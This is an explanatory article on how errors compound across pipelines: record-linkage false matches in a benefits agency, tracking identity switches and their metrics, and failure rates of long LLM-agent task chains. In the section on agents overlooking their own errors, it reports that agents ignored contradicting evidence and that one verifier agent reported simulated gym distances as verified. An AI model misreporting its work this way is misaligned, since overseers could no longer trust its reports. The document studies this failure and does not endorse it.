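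Improving the identity module could even spoil the scoring model's calibration. If the agency raises the share of correct links to 99% but keeps the old scoring model, people with 1,500 euros on file are overpaid by 596 euros on average, while the model still predicts 560. The analyst has to refit the model to benefit fully from the better links.

The shrinkage to λβ holds only if false matches are random, and they rarely are. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, give a more general formula, in which the slope in the linked file is

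λ · (slope among right links) + (1 − λ) · (slope among false links).

Identity modules compare details such as age and address, which may be related to wages and overpayments. If false matches usually join people from the same district, for example, the mismatched pairs still reflect any differences between rich and poor districts. If 90% of links are right and the slope among false links is half the true slope, the estimated slope shrinks by 5%. It would shrink by 10% if the slope among false links were zero.

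False matches may also be more common at some wages than at others. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) gives a simulated example in which the chance of a mismatch depends on the predictor. A standard statistical correction still left a bias in this example because it assumed that mismatches were unrelated to the data.

### Stricter matching changes who is in the data

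Accepting only the most certain links reduces false matches, but *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also selects people with distinctive details. The identity module in the earlier example linked two records for a Jana but would have left two equally similar records for a Jane unlinked, because Jane is a more common name. A file built under a strict threshold will therefore contain too many people with rare names. If they differ from others in their work or their claims, a scoring model trained on this file may not suit the rest of the population.

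The *FlexRL* paper illustrates the trade-off with a Bank of Italy survey of household income. In one region, 1,479 people took part in 2012 and 1,524 in 2014, and 898 took part both times. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof linked the two waves without the survey's own identifiers, then used those identifiers to check the result. They then measured how well the retirement age people expected in 2012 predicted their answer in 2014.

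False matches distorted the slope when the threshold was low, and at a very high threshold the remaining true matches were so unusual that they distorted it too. An intermediate threshold gave a slope closer to the correct one, but it missed about three quarters of the people who took part twice, and 16% of the 282 links it kept joined two different people. Few agencies would know these error rates for their own data, since they usually have no identifiers to check against.

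*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, July 2026) is a scoping review of 13 publications, 11 of which reported that linkage errors had a considerable impact on the findings. Five of the 11 concerned hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events such as deaths occur in two groups. Two concerned odds ratios, and four concerned rates or other ratios. False matches made estimated effects smaller, while missed matches made estimates less precise and excluded some groups more than others.

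The direction of these effects agrees with the mathematics and is reassuringly consistent across several kinds of statistic. The 85% figure doesn't mean that 85% of studies with linked data are unreliable, because researchers are more likely to study linkage error where they already suspect a problem. The evidence base is also small, at 13 publications. The reviewers found only seven of these by searching the medical database Embase and the other six in reference lists and by hand, so there may be more.

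### One link can merge two people

Most people have many records, and identity modules usually group them by a rule called transitive closure. If record A matches B and B matches C, the module files all three under one person, even if it never compared A with C.

Chaining is useful because it repairs missed matches. Doidge and Harron point out that failing to link A to C does no harm if both link to B. But chaining also spreads false matches. Suppose one woman has 10 records and another has 15, and the identity module has grouped both sets correctly. If it then falsely links one record from the first group to one from the second, chaining assigns all 25 records to the same person.

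*Case Count Metric for Comparative Analysis of Entity Resolution Results* (2026) explains that an evaluation of grouped records counts every pair in a group as linked, whether directly or indirectly. A group of 10 records contains 45 pairs and a group of 15 contains 105, so if both groups are correct, there are 150 correct pairs. One false link between the groups adds 10 × 15 = 150 wrong pairs, and precision falls from 100% to 50%.

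Counting only direct links gives a very different figure. The module needs at least 9 links to hold the first group together and 14 for the second. The false link brings the total to 24, so 96% of the links are right. Both figures are valid, but the scoring module uses the whole group, which now mixes two people's data. The tracking module may then take the most recent address in the group, which belongs to only one of them.

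The record that joins two groups often contains very little information. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle. Their phone numbers and addresses differ, so a direct comparison would probably keep them apart. A third record contains only the name. It matches both restaurants well because its empty fields can't conflict with theirs, and chaining these matches then merges the two restaurants.

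Pavani and colleagues measured the effect of chaining on six public datasets using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. They compared chaining with a baseline in which each record could join only its best match. On a dataset of 5 million records, chaining cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values joined unrelated records into enormous groups. On a much smaller collection of bibliographic references, it raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 by recovering matches that the baseline had missed.

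They conclude that chaining is safe if precision is above 0.9 beforehand, but their own results include an exception. On a dataset of geographical settlements, chaining lowered precision from 0.994 to 0.720 and the F1 score from 0.889 to 0.771. A module that makes very few false links can still do a lot of harm if those links join large groups.

Lauren, White and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic linkage with graphs*, warn that the risk of such mergers grows with the population. They work with South Africa's national HIV cohort, which contains more than 2 billion laboratory records. About 85% of the records have no unique identifier, so linkage determines which test results make up a patient's history. Two dense groups of records joined by a single link probably belong to two people. In their study, methods that account for this pattern reduced linkage error by up to 66% compared with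 chaining.

### More records bring more false matches

Larger files cause trouble even without chaining, as they did for Jana's match. When two files both double in size, the number of true pairs doubles but the number of possible pairs quadruples. Suppose two files list the same people once each, and the identity module finds 95% of the true pairs and wrongly links one in every 10 million pairs of strangers:

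| People in each file | True links | False links | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 million | 950,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| 10 million | 9.5 million | 10 million | 49% |

If a country of 10 million bought this module because a city had tested it on 10,000 residents and found almost no errors, half the country's links would be false.

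The agency can keep precision steady by requiring more evidence for each link as the files grow. Each tenfold increase in size makes a true pair ten times rarer among all pairs, so a link needs about 3.3 more points of match weight to be equally credible. But the stricter threshold causes more missed matches. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) describes this tradeoff occurring without human intervention. When artificial records made one of the files larger, the linkage methods made fewer false links but also found fewer true ones.

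Testing on a small sample can hide false matches. In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2022) tested a linkage algorithm whose true precision on the full data was 52%. When they calculated precision only among the records of randomly selected people, as many evaluators do, the estimates were usually close to 100% and never below 80%. A random sample rarely contains two people with similar names, so most opportunities for a false match disappear.

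They had noticed the same discrepancy at PatentsView, a public website that groups US patents by inventor. Earlier tests had reported nearly perfect precision. Two staff members separately checked the patents of the same 100 inventors. After correcting for how the inventors were sampled, Binette and colleagues estimated a precision of 88% from one person's work and 87% from the other's. Two older datasets gave estimates of 79% and 91%. The staff probably overlooked some errors, so the true figures may be slightly lower.

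### Whose records go wrong

Linkage errors affect some groups more than others. Christen and Schnell (2021), in *Big Data is not the New Oil*, list several reasons. Migrants may have names that don't fit the Western pattern of first, middle and last name. Young people move house more often than older people, and women are more likely than men to change their surname when they marry. Christen and Schnell draw on decades of experience with population databases but don't give error rates for each group. Still, the match weights from the earlier example show how such differences could arise.

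If a clerk swaps someone's first name and surname, the first name no longer agrees with the one in the other file. It then contributes −3.3 points to the match score instead of +7.5, a loss of 10.8, even though every letter is correct. The surname loses points for the same reason. A missed match is therefore more likely for people whose names officials often misread.

False matches can also be more common in particular groups. Christen and Schnell mention that staff often enter 1 January when they don't know someone's day and month of birth. Two strangers with this default date would gain 8.4 points for agreeing on the day and month, as much as two people who really share a birthday. A person with an unfamiliar name and an unknown birth date could therefore face a higher risk of both false and missed matches, and moving the threshold would only reduce one risk by increasing the other.

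Harron and colleagues add that data quality can vary with ethnicity, age, health and socio-economic status, and that small groups are often the worst affected. Results can be badly biased even if the overall error rate is low. One way this happens, according to Kamat and Gutman, is that groups whose records are less likely to link disappear from the analysis.

In the agency's pipeline, people in such a group may instead attract suspicion. Suppose 100,000 working claimants have correctly declared their wages, and the agency uses their declarations to clear them. The identity module misses the declarations of 2% of the 95,000 claimants in the majority and 6% of the 5,000 in a minority. The overall rate of missed matches is 2.2%, close to the majority's 2%. But 1,900 people in the majority and 300 in the minority now appear to have hidden their wages. If the scoring module flags 90% of them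 for a visit, an honest worker in the minority is three times as likely to receive one as an honest worker in the majority, even though the scoring module treats identical files the same way and doesn't use information about ethnicity.

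## How do errors build up when a system tracks people or objects over time?

An identity module decides once whether two records belong together, while a tracking module makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, many times a second in video. Each tracking decision starts from the result of the previous one, so one mistake can affect every later frame, even if the module makes no others.

Most video trackers use a method called tracking by detection. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, describe a basic version that repeats four steps for every frame:

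1. A detector draws a box around each person it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The tracker drops boxes with low scores.
2. The tracker predicts where each person it is already following should be now. The boxes it has assigned to one person so far make up a track. A formula called a Kalman filter extends each track, assuming that the person keeps moving at the same speed in the same direction.
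3. The tracker compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones. For each pair, it divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. It then picks the one-to-one assignment with the most overlap and rejects pairs that overlap too little.
4. A detected box without a partner opens a provisional track, which the tracker confirms after a few more matches. If a confirmed track has no partner, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a while, about a second in the setting that Yang and colleagues chose, and then closes it.

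### Broken tracks and identity switches

Suppose a man walks behind a parked van and the detector misses him until he comes out. If that takes half a second, his predicted position is probably close enough for the tracker to pick him up again. If it takes two seconds, the tracker has closed his track and treats him as a new person. The tracker can also lose him after a shorter gap if he turns around behind the van, because it predicted that he would keep walking in a straight line.

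Isolated misses rarely break a track. If a detector missed a person in a random 10% of frames, it would almost never miss them thirty times in a row. But real misses come in runs, because an obstruction such as a passing van can hide a person for many consecutive frames. Tracks are therefore vulnerable to correlated errors, as backup systems are.

A wrong assignment usually does more damage. If two women cross in front of the camera, the tracker may assign each woman's box to the other's track, which is called an identity switch. In the next frame, the tracker predicts each track's position from the wrong woman's box, so the wrong woman's box fits best again. The one primary error therefore carries into every later frame.

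A tracker that relies only on position has a b close to zero in the earlier recovery formula. Suppose such a tracker keeps each person's identity from one frame to the next 99.9% of the time. At 30 frames a second, it has the right identity for 74% of people after ten seconds and 17% after a minute. Real identity switches happen mostly when people cross paths, so the tracker is much less likely to misidentify someone walking alone than these figures suggest, and may be more likely to misidentify someone in a crowd.

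The best time to correct a switch is immediately after it happens. *FC-Track* (2026) presents a tracker that rechecks the assignments of people whose boxes have just overlapped, so that a brief mix-up doesn't become a long one.

The detector's settings also affect tracking errors. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) tracked drones with a laser scanner. A detector tuned to avoid false detections led to the fewest identity switches, but it missed drones at critical moments, which left gaps in their tracks.

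### Three scores for the same mistake

Whether a tracker looks good depends heavily on how its evaluators count identity errors. Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, compare the most common scores. The oldest of the three discussed here, MOTA, adds up all errors and divides them by the number of true boxes:

MOTA = 1 − (missed boxes + false boxes + identity switches) / true boxes.

Suppose a person is on camera for 100 frames and the tracker finds her in all of them, but halfway through it gives her a new ID number. That counts as one identity switch, so MOTA is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99.

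IDF1 pairs each person with at most one track for the whole video, so only one of the woman's two tracks can count as hers. The 50 boxes in that track are correct. The 50 boxes in the other track count as false, and her 50 true boxes in the same frames count as missed. IDF1 is twice the number of correct boxes, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false boxes and the missed boxes, or 100/(100 + 50 + 50) = 0.5.

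HOTA combines a score for detection with one for association, which means keeping the same identity over time:

HOTA = √(DetA × AssA).

DetA is the number of correctly detected boxes divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. Here it is 1. To calculate AssA, take each correct box and look at the track and the person it belongs to. Divide the number of boxes that the track and the person share by the number that belong to either, then average the results. Each of the woman's tracks shares 50 boxes with her, out of 100, so AssA is 0.5 and HOTA is 0.71. (The full version also averages over stricter and looser rules for how well a box must fit. The example assumes that all boxes fit perfectly.)

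The table compares this case with three others, each 100 frames long:

| What happens | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker misses one person in one frame | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One person's track breaks halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two people swap tracks halfway | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Two people swap tracks halfway and swap back ten frames later | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) falls by the same amount whether the tracker misses a person in one frame or swaps two people's identities for half the video. It falls further if the tracker corrects the swap, because the correction counts as another identity switch.

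Only HOTA distinguishes a broken track from a swap. The difference matters in a decision pipeline because a broken track leaves a gap in someone's history, like a missed match between records, while a swap puts one person's movements into another person's history, like a false match.

IDF1 can rise when a tracker detects a person in fewer frames. If the tracker in the second row had stopped detecting the woman after frame 50, its IDF1 would have been 0.67 instead of 0.50, although it would have found her in only half as many frames. HOTA would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.50. For live decisions, however, HOTA has the drawback of counting switches that happen after the decision, so Luiten and colleagues propose a version that uses only the frames up to the present.

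They also examined the ten best trackers as of April 2020 on MOT17, a standard set of videos filmed in streets and shopping centres. Missed and false boxes outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average. Across 175 trackers, a score that ignored switches explained more than 99% of the variation in MOTA, so choosing a tracker by its MOTA mostly means choosing it for its detector.

### Which step causes the identity errors?

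Yang and colleagues improved a basic tracker one component at a time and tested it on DanceTrack, a set of videos of dancers who look alike and move unpredictably. By the time the tracker combined position with appearance, AssA had risen from 0.36 to 0.49, while MOTA rose from 0.91 to 0.92 and DetA stayed at about 0.80 throughout. These videos remain hard even for a tracker whose MOTA seems excellent.

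Low AssA can result from errors in the assignment step or from poor boxes, which also lead to wrong assignments. Researchers can separate the two causes by giving the tracker the true boxes instead of the detector's. *Benchmarking pig detection and tracking under diverse and challenging conditions* (2025) reports that two standard trackers reached an AssA of 0.98 on pig videos when given perfect boxes, so detection was their main obstacle. Using a different tracker can also help, since two others in the study were better at association despite having worse detections.

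*HDST-GNN* (2026) gives figures for both clean and noisy boxes in video filmed from drones:

| Tracker | Switches with perfect boxes | Switches with noisy boxes |
|---|---|---|
| SORT, a simple tracker that uses only position | 144 | 1,264 |
| HDST-GNN, which also learns what objects look like | 28 | 638 |

SORT made 144 identity switches when given perfect bounding boxes, and these are the tracker's primary errors. The other 1,120 or so are propagated errors, and their number depends on how much artificial noise the researchers added.

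The newer tracker made 81% fewer identity switches than the older one when given perfect bounding boxes, but only 49% fewer with noisy ones. Testing both trackers only on perfect boxes would therefore have overstated the newer one's advantage on noisy boxes.

### A model in which errors trigger errors

Comparing clean and noisy input shows how many errors propagate in total, but not when they occur. Pan and colleagues, whose distinction between primary and propagated errors appeared earlier, model the timing as well. In their model, a module's error rate at time t is

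λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α · exp(−β(t − tⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all earlier errors in the stage just before it, at times tⱼ. The constant λ₀ is the rate of primary errors. Each upstream error immediately raises the rate by α, and the increase then fades at a speed set by β. Over time, one upstream error causes α/β further errors on average. If several upstream modules feed the same module, each has its own α and β.

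In one of the paper's numerical tests, a module makes 0.5 primary errors per unit of time. Two upstream modules make 0.2 errors each in the same time, and each of those errors causes an average of 0.3 more in the downstream module. The downstream module's total error rate is therefore 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.62, and about one in five of its errors is propagated from upstream.

Since logs don't show whether an error was primary or propagated, Pan and colleagues estimate the model's parameters using expectation–maximization. They first guess the parameters and calculate, for every error, the probability that it was primary and the probability that each earlier upstream error triggered it. The probability that an error is primary is λ₀/λ(t). In the example, a single recent upstream error raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.59, so an error at that moment has an 85% chance of being primary. They then use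 these probabilities as weights to calculate better parameters, and repeat both steps until the values settle.

Comparing every error with every earlier upstream one takes too long for large logs, so Pan and colleagues cut the log into time windows and consider only triggers within the same window. If the windows are too short, analysts attribute errors triggered upstream to the module itself. When a log of 5,000 time units was cut into 100 windows, the estimates were about as accurate as those from the uncut log. With 500 windows, the estimated primary rate rose to 0.53 and the estimated number of triggered errors dropped from 0.3 to 0.25.

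To test the model, researchers built an error injector into a driving simulator. The simulated car has one module that detects objects in camera images, another that detects them in laser scans, and a third that combines both results to locate the objects. The injector intercepts messages between modules and corrupts them with a chosen probability. For the camera module, this probability was 40% in snow, 55% in rain and 60% in fog, based on published tests in real weather. For the laser module, it was 25% in snow, 50% in rain and 60% in fog.

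Pan and colleagues fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each 200-second run and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds, repeating this thirty times for each kind of weather. They compared it with three standard reliability models that ignore error propagation. Their model had the lowest average prediction error in every scenario, but its advantage was clear only when the bad weather came and went. In constant weather, all the models did about equally well.

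This result makes sense because if upstream errors arrive at a steady rate, the errors they trigger do too, and a model with one constant rate can predict the total. But that model doesn't show how much of the total comes from upstream, so an engineer who wants to know which module to repair still needs the propagation term.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler version with a single camera in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*. Its average prediction error was lower than a constant-rate model's by 15% for images distorted by raindrops, 54% for noisy images and 34% for damaged ones. Both experiments took place in simulators, and the 2026 paper leaves tests on real driving data to future work.

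When a car misses an object in one image, the effect of the error can fade because a new image soon arrives, but an identity switch lasts until something corrects it. If a system updates its records with its own output, the effect of an error can grow over time.

### Wrong sightings that change the file

People's faces age and their addresses change, so many systems update their description of a person whenever they recognise that person. *A novel classification-selection approach for the self updating of template-based face recognition* (2019) describes the usual procedure for faces, in which the system decides whose face a new image shows, then adds the image to that person's stored images if it is similar enough. Because the system assigns the label itself, a wrongly labelled image can become part of the reference for later decisions. *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric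 Systems* (2012) warns that adding an impostor's samples to a reference can make it less like its owner and more likely to match other impostors.

In video, a tracking error can reinforce itself within a second. Many trackers store a numerical summary of each person's appearance and, after every match, update it to a blend of 90% old summary and 10% new image. If the tracker switches to the wrong person, more than half of the summary describes that person by the seventh frame, and 96% does after 30 frames. Comparing appearances might have revealed the switch at first, but by then the wrong person matches the summary.

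Direct measurements of this feedback are harder to find. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of updating the summary, using appearance alone to match the dancers. Keeping 50 separate images gave an AssA of 0.17, the 90–10 blend gave 0.15, and a blend weighted by the detector's confidence gave 0.10. They suggest that frequent updates made the last method noisy. But in their settings it gives a new image at most 5% of the weight, compared with 10% in the 90–10 blend, so it may adapt too slowly. The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of wrong and right matches.

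The benefits agency has the same problem with addresses. The two Janas' records differ only in postcode, and their match weight of 19.3 is below the threshold of 21.5. If a clerk mistakenly files the working Jana's change-of-address form under the claimant, the claimant's file will contain the other woman's postcode. The next record from that address will then match the file on every field and score 37.0, so the system will link it automatically. The clerk's mistake raises the odds of that match by a factor of about 200,000, and the tracking module may then send the officer to the wrong woman's home.

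According to *Performance Evaluation of Biometric Template Update* (2012), a system should add few impostor samples to an owner's reference if it sees many of the owner's samples before any impostor's, because the reference has by then become specialised to the owner. A long history doesn't protect the claimant in this way if the identity module accepts a new record that matches even one record in her file, because each additional record gives strangers another chance to match.

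To see how much feedback can matter, suppose 1,000 claimants each have a near-double who generates one record a month. The module misfiles that record 1% of the time if the claimant's file is clean, but 90% of the time once the file contains one of the double's records. After a year, the results with and without this feedback are as follows:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with at least one wrong record | 114 | 114 |
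| Wrong records in total | 120 | about 690 |
| Claimants with three or more wrong records | fewer than 1 | about 94 |

With feedback, each affected person here ends up with about six wrong records instead of one, although the number of people affected stays the same. An agency might try to protect honest claimants by flagging only those with at least three months of undeclared wages. That rule would spare practically all of these people if there were no feedback, but with feedback about 94 of the 114 would still meet the three-month threshold, because each person's wrong records all come from one initial mistake.

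## Do long chains of AI steps fail as fast as multiplication predicts?

In experiments, some chains of AI steps have failed much less often than multiplication predicts, and others more often. If every step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, the product rule predicts that the chance of finishing without an error drops below one half at the 69th step. A language-model agent can easily take that many steps on one job, so the rule seems to imply that only a nearly perfect model could reliably complete long tasks.

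Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the rule around to ask how long a task can get before its success rate falls below a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p),

rounded up to a whole step. For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|
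| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, because it relies on the product rule's assumptions and also on accuracy staying constant. They then tested whether accuracy does stay constant.

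### Accuracy falls as the chain gets longer

Their task requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, it gets one word and adds that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

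To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Very large models handled a long correct history well, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

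Self-conditioning disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Such models can also carry out much longer tasks. GPT-5, from 2025, added more than 2,100 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The product rule would require about 99.99% accuracy per step to achieve this.

Self-conditioning, like the higher error rate after a mistake discussed earlier, affects only runs that already contain a mistake. Error-free runs get shorter because accuracy still declines even when every earlier step is correct.

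### A half-life for AI agents

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a human. Its researchers tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time, known as its 50% time horizon.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it takes a human. The length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its 50% horizon, is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate. The length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life, and the length for 99% about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent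 in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error.

Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. It gives the success rate on a task of length t as

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k),

where c sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were around 0.6 for the agents and 0.37 for humans. Every agent's k was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), to give up the constant rate.

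The two models differ considerably away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a horizon of one hour, they predict:

| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

A third curve, which METR uses, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord therefore calls horizons at that level of reliability "deeply uncertain", which is a problem for anyone who wants to automate decisions about people.

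### How a rising hazard can look like a falling one

Each of METR's tasks has only one length, so these curves compare short tasks with different, longer ones and don't show how the hazard changes within a task. Ord warned in a footnote that this comparison could mislead if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out how misleading it could be.

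Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and the hazard rises from hour to hour in both groups:

| Task length | Hazard in last hour, hard | Hazard in last hour, easy | Success, hard | Success, easy | Success, all tasks | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2% | 50% | 98% | 74% | 26% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 3% | 20% | 95% | 58% | 22% |
| 3 hours | 70% | 4% | 6% | 91% | 49% | 15% |
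| 4 hours | 80% | 5% | 1% | 87% | 44% | 10% |

On every task, agents become more likely to fail as they go on, but an analyst who has only the success rates for all tasks combined would calculate the hazards in the last column and conclude that agents get safer. The mixture of easy and hard cases discussed earlier made a constant hazard seem to fall, and a strong enough mixture can make even a rising hazard seem to fall.

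Zhao proves that the k within tasks can be any value at or above the k of a Weibull curve fitted across tasks. Hamilton's k of 0.6 therefore rules out only hazards within tasks that fall more steeply than a Weibull hazard with k = 0.6. The hazard within tasks could still be constant or rising.

Running each task more than once helps to separate the two explanations. In the example, 74% of single runs on one-hour tasks succeed. If all these tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 55% of the time. They actually both succeed 61% of the time, which shows that some of the tasks are harder than others. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. For a one-hour task, that means a two-hour task if k = 1 and an 85-minute task if k = 2.

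Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data. In the older release, the estimates for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising hazard. In the newer one, the estimates for nine of ten models did, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had measured human completion times rather than estimated them. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore fragile, and the earlier evidence for a falling hazard is no stronger.

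### The same steps can be harder in a longer task

Even repeated runs reveal the hazard within a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and shows that results recorded only at the end of tasks usually can't reveal whether it is false.

Zhao tested whether lengthening a task makes its early steps less accurate. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists of numbers, and asked it to repeatedly multiply by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. Each 24-step task was identical to the first half of a 48-step task. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Lengthening the task also made its early steps less accurate in three further experiments, one of them with a second model. Longer lists in the prompt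 caused most of the effect in the first model and about half of it in the second.

Multiplication greatly overestimated the success rate here. If the second 24 steps had been no riskier than the first, at least about half of the 48-step runs would have been correct throughout, because 72% squared is 51%. By Zhao's figures, at most 22% were. In another experiment, Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task that started from the correct intermediate value, and the error rate fell to about that of a short task.

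The experiments suggest that it is risky to predict a long task's success from tests of its parts. They used two small open models and a purely arithmetic task, so they don't establish how quickly agents fail at office work.

### Twenty subtasks that did better than the product

In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found a large departure from what multiplication predicts, in the other direction. They built simulated web services in which an agent has to complete up to 20 subtasks in a row. In one subtask, a nightly data request fails because an access token has expired. The agent has to renew the token, fetch the current reading and return it with its reference number.

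Nineteen models tried every task five times. Each subtask also exists as a separate task, so Wan and colleagues could multiply the separate pass rates and compare the product with the pass rate for the whole chain. For chains of two subtasks, both figures were about 84%. For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the actual pass rate was 74.4%. They calculated the product separately for each model and each simulated service, so the gap doesn't come from mixing strong models with weak ones or easy services with hard ones.

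Grading probably explains part of the gap. An agent passes a standalone subtask only if it leaves the service in the right state and returns the right answer. In a chain, the grader checks only the final answer, the final state and any earlier states that later work depends on. Multiplying the standalone pass rates therefore counts the risk of a wrong answer on each of the twenty subtasks, even though the chain is graded only on the last answer.

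Few subtasks depend on each other, so an agent can sometimes skip work. Successful runs of the 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 calls, fewer than one per subtask. The average pass rate for single subtasks was 92.9%. If a typical chain's grade depended on only four subtasks, the product rule would have predicted the observed result of about 74% (0.929⁴).

The 74.4% pass rate also excludes two of the eleven services with full-length chains, because no model ever passed their 20-subtask versions. Including them lowers the rate to 60.9%. For both services, the grader checks intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. Wan and colleagues had reason to exclude them, but doing so removed chains with especially strict checks on intermediate work.

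Wan and colleagues also suggest that success is correlated within a run, because a model that handles a service's early subtasks tends to handle the later ones. This is plausible, and it would raise the chain's success rate. Measuring how much would require grading every subtask inside the chain as strictly as when it stands alone. For now, the experiment shows that the final result is right far more often than multiplication predicts, but some of the twenty subtasks may still have been wrong.

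Failures clustered on particular tasks. The weakest model passed 68.5% of its attempts. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have passed all five attempts on about 15% of them, but it did so on 42%. Among failed runs of the 20-subtask chains on the nine remaining services, 77% passed every check on the service's state and failed only on the final answer. Nearly all of these runs came from two services, so the failures had more to do with those tasks than with the length of the chain.

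### Agents often overlook evidence of their own errors

A chain can succeed more often than multiplication predicts if its agents notice and repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The language model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error that led to the failure first appeared.

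In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through. The typical run continued for another two thirds of its length before the failure became visible. An error can send agents into a loop, which lengthens the run and makes the error's relative position earlier, so this doesn't prove that early steps are the riskiest.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven cases. In 41 they received it but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent whose job was to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated", then reported those gyms as verified.

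An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

These figures can't be used to estimate b, the chance of recovery in the earlier formula, because the sample included only failed runs. It left out any run in which an agent caught its error and finished the task correctly. People also need to check the annotations. Human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs, and the starting point Claude marked was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases, though the two labels don't mean quite the same thing.

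### Do teams of agents multiply errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and MIT, that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and teams with a coordinator 4.4-fold. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Single agents in the study failed 53.4% of their tasks, so a team that failed every task would have only 1.9 times their failure rate.

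*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives another limit. If each of n agents handles one part of a task and is equally likely to make a mistake, and nobody checks their work, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. The teams in the main experiments had at most four agents.

The 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work failures of coordination cause, which Kim and colleagues derived from the text that agents produced while working. They also calculated the ratio of failed tasks and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates across the six sets of tasks give similar or slightly lower ratios:

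| Design | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Reported amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, outputs simply joined | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Coordinator plus some debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

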